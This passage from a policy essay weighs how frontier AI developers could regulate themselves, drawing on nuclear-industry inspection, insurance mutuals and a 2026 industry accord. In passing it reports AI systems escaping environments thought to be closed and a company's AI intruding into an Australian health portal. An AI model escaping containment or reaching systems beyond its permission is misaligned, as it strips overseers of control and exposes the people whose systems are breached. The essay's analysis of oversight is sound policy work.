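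Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy offer a partial reply. They would separate defining "safe" and "tested" from running the tests, and AI companies could not fund the definitions. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering body. This is a better answer to Gomez's question about who writes the rules than the planned Standards Authority, which three of the largest developers are founding. A small company would still have to pay for its own compliance.

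The authors also doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want an international body instead. In an open letter of 13 October, they argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act may well be adequate for models offered in Europe, but it does not oblige laboratories elsewhere to secure models they are still testing. WANO's experience suggests that the scientists' plan has a limit too. WANO signed up every nuclear operator in the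 world, but could not make TEPCO act when the Japanese regulator did not.

### What an inspector could measure

Victor warns that review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". INPO's teams knew what a well-run control room looked like because they had seen dozens. AI has no settled science of assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations piece. Tests stop being useful once models reach the top scores, testers often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may describe a system that its developer has since changed.

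According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord does not specify what an auditor must test, leaving that for others to decide. It does list subjects for companies to monitor: cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or get into systems in unintended ways.

Even experienced inspectors miss problems they are not looking for. INPO's inspections did not keep acid from eating through the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, and WANO's reviews did not cover whether Fukushima could survive a larger tsunami. An AI industry body would face the same risk, and its inspectors would understand the technology less well than nuclear inspectors understand reactors.

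A model's containment would be easier to inspect than its capabilities. The 400 scientists want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, with independent oversight. An inspector can check whether a test machine has a route to the internet even if nobody can predict what the model would do with it. Asilomar dealt with uncertainty similarly, through sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. But the inspector would have to test the barriers, because several of the AI systems that escaped in 2026 were in environments their developers thought were closed. An audit that only confirmed that a containment plan existed, like Responsible Care's early checks on emergency plans, would have passed all of those environments.

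The scientists also want the international body to keep a registry of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. It would serve some of the same purposes as INPO's event reports, and outsiders could use it to check whether members of a scheme do better than other companies, as researchers did with the Toxics Release Inventory. CNA reported that Altman has called for "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents. Yet the public learned of his company's intrusion into an Australian health portal three months later, from the prime minister. A registry that relied on voluntary reporting would probably omit some of the most important incidents.

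### Lending engineers and showing secrets

About two-thirds of an INPO inspection team were engineers on loan from utilities or employees of other plants. Victor does not expect AI companies to copy this, because few would give up important staff or risk their intellectual property. He would instead directly hire engineers who worry about keeping AI under control, and pay them well enough to stay. INPO also employs permanent inspectors, so the idea has a precedent. But permanent inspectors have no home company to take lessons back to, and after a few years they may know less than the people they inspect.

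Secrets are a bigger obstacle for AI companies, which compete on what they know, than they were for utilities, which bought reactors from the same few manufacturers. Governments also have an interest in these secrets. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and his co-authors point out that a body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Some of its findings might need to be classified, but if it handed everything to the intelligence agencies, it would lose much of its value as a public safeguard.

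Outside testers currently see only what a company agrees to show them, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. According to Sanger, the accord's signatories committed to go further and have outside experts inside their development process who could blow the whistle, an idea he traces to international nuclear inspectors. Victor thinks Amodei's embedded evaluators would do a job similar to INPO's but lack the independence it requires. General Electric's engineers at Peach Bottom had similar access and a similar lack of independence. They worked the same shifts as the operators and so saw them asleep, but they could not get the company that was paying for them to act and had to go to the NRC.

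Who should pay for oversight is a hard question in every industry. A Council on Foreign Relations paper compares industry funding with the credit-rating agencies, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis after banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. FINRA addresses the problem with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, though critics worry that the public members' own interests can drift. INPO took its members' money and had a board of their executives, yet it still gave some members the lowest grade. It could do that because a utility that disliked its grade could not switch to another evaluator, whereas an AI company under the accord can choose its auditor.

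### What a breach would cost

A utility that left INPO would put its insurance at risk, whereas an AI company that ignored the accord would face no penalty under it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* examines the accord's wording. It was written by a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) who negotiated binding agreements with companies, which the law requires to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord says that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers of control, so nobody could prove a breach of that provision. It uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly. The accord also doesn't change their commercial reasons to keep going.

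The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more hopeful. It argues that the FTC could act against a company that fails to keep its public promises. The FTC would struggle to prove a breach of the September text, but the statement of 3 December is more definite. In it, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that falsely told the public it had done so. However, a company can withdraw its promise first, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

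Customers could also put commercial pressure on AI developers. American chemical distributors accepted compulsory audits because their suppliers wanted them, and their association expelled companies that refused. If large businesses or government departments bought only from AI developers with an approved auditor, a developer would lose sales by avoiding inspection. This could work for rules on testing, but a customer that wants the most capable model is unlikely to insist that nobody build it.

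### Could an insurer play NEIL's part?

NEIL has leverage over the utilities because it is now the only seller of insurance they need. It requires its policyholders to belong to INPO. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout presents this arrangement as a model for AI. He expects regulation through insurance to be effective against catastrophic risks, and possibly more effective than public institutions can be at present.

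Ordinary insurers cannot restrain the largest AI developers now, because these companies can get so little insurance that they have little to fear from losing it. People who specialise in insuring AI put the developers' possible liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Munich Re, one of the few companies that insure errors by AI models, offers cover of up to $50 million, so it would take 2,000 policies of that size to pay for $100 billion of damage. The head of another AI insurer said the big developers would gladly buy cover worth billions, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

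Insurers hold back from covering AI partly because one fault could affect many customers at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that an executive at the broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims that all stem from one AI provider's error. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity, and its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Allen calls for government policy to help rebuild the market.

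Several authors therefore propose that developers insure one another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a nonprofit mutual modeled on NEIL. Commercial insurers would help, but most of the money would come from elsewhere. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani, who are all connected with AIUC, expect such a mutual to enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research, because its members' own money would be at stake. An article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that if developers shared liability for harm that one of them could not pay for, they would have a reason to watch one another and might set up a mutual for protection, as many large American law firms have done.

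A mutual insurer formed by AI companies would have very few members. The Price-Anderson pool spreads the cost of a nuclear accident over 95 reactors, at about $158 million each. If the accord's six signatories shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe nearly $17 billion. A liability that large would give companies a strong reason to inspect their competitors, but also a strong reason not to join. A weakness shared by all their models could also lead to several claims at once, when the members were least able to pay.

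Other proposals bring in more money:

- Catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends, pay investors interest but take their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would presumably charge a careless developer more.
- Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes compulsory liability insurance, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for the very worst events.

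Trout would focus the mutual on catastrophes instead of routine losses. He argues that it is unlikely to form unless the government requires developers to insure against catastrophes, and that the rule should bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns. A developer that used one would only be insuring itself. A mandate could create a very large penalty, because a developer that lost its cover would lose the right to operate. Few other penalties come close to the 450 needed for a halt in the ten-firm example.

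Insurance can also make people less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Trout accepts this and argues that an insurer helps only if its inspections and conditions reduce risk by more than the coverage increases it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers' inspections and conditions can do this, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, while an auditor hired by the developer does not. Its example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate vehicles. But car insurers see many crashes every year and can correct their ratings, while an insurer of AI catastrophes might wait decades for its first claim.

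Peach Bottom is another reason for doubt, because there is no record that NEIL acted on INPO's low grades before the NRC shut the reactors down. An insurer may hesitate to confront one of its owners even when it has money at stake and the right information.

Insurers' leverage over AI companies depends on liability law. Companies need billions of dollars of cover only if a court might order them to pay that much, and Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that liability for frontier AI is unresolved in the United States. If Congress shielded developers from liability, a mutual insurer would have little left to insure. Some people in government and the industry oppose such a shield because they think exposure to lawsuits is what makes developers manage risk. Even with liability in place, premiums cannot reflect a disaster so large that neither the insurer nor the courts would survive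 it.

### Whether government can still threaten

Firms in finance, biotechnology and aviation regulate themselves partly because they expect the government to step in if they don't. Victor's greatest doubt is whether AI companies face the same pressure, because government, he writes, "seems to have lost that ability to intervene credibly", whoever is in the White House. He concludes that the companies will have to build the system themselves.

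The events of 2026 suggest he is too pessimistic about the government's ability but perhaps right about its reliability. Officials improvised regulation twice that summer over fears about hacking, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In July the White House was also reviewing a proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's help, for a body like FINRA. By September the administration had settled for an accord that it cannot enforce.

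A standing threat of government intervention supports self-regulation better than an improvised one. In Van Koten's model, an industry body does enough checking to keep the government out because it knows how much is enough. AI companies do not know this. The Cato Institute complains that the accord leaves unclear when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. Cato is worried about the companies, but the vagueness also weakens self-regulation, because a developer that cannot tell what would keep officials away has less reason to pay for it.

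The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the drafters knew voluntary pledges would not be enough. President Biden followed the commitments with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Buchanan, who has also consulted for Anthropic, thinks the federal government will have to act again.

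Victor would probably answer that waiting for Washington would take too long. The 400 scientists take a middle course, asking developers to adopt strict containment immediately while governments work towards a formal regime. The nuclear case supports doing both. The utilities decided to create INPO before the Kemeny Commission reported, but the NRC already had the power to close their plants.

### Time to act

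Even a body with all these advantages could be too slow. An INPO inspection took about five or six weeks, including studying data beforehand and writing the report, while Hassabis would give his testers at most 30 days before a release. INPO also waited up to two years before inspecting a plant again, unless it was worried.

INPO took much longer to act on a bad result. In December 1984 it found that Peach Bottom was getting worse, but it didn't write to the company's board until January 1988, 37 months later. If an AI body found a similar problem in December 2026 and moved at the same pace, its letter would arrive in January 2030. Pachocki expects that AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027. He may be wrong, and a company that sells AI has reasons to predict rapid progress. But even if those advances came two years later, in 2029, the letter would arrive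 too late.

Permanent evaluators inside each company would notice trouble sooner. But at Peach Bottom, INPO noticed in good time and then spent three years trying to persuade two executives. An AI body could avoid some of that delay by deciding in advance which findings go straight to a company's board and the government, and which stop a training run. INPO moved in this direction, and by 2010 its lowest grade was supposed to mean a shutdown. AI companies would have to agree to such triggers before any of them knew whose model would set one off.
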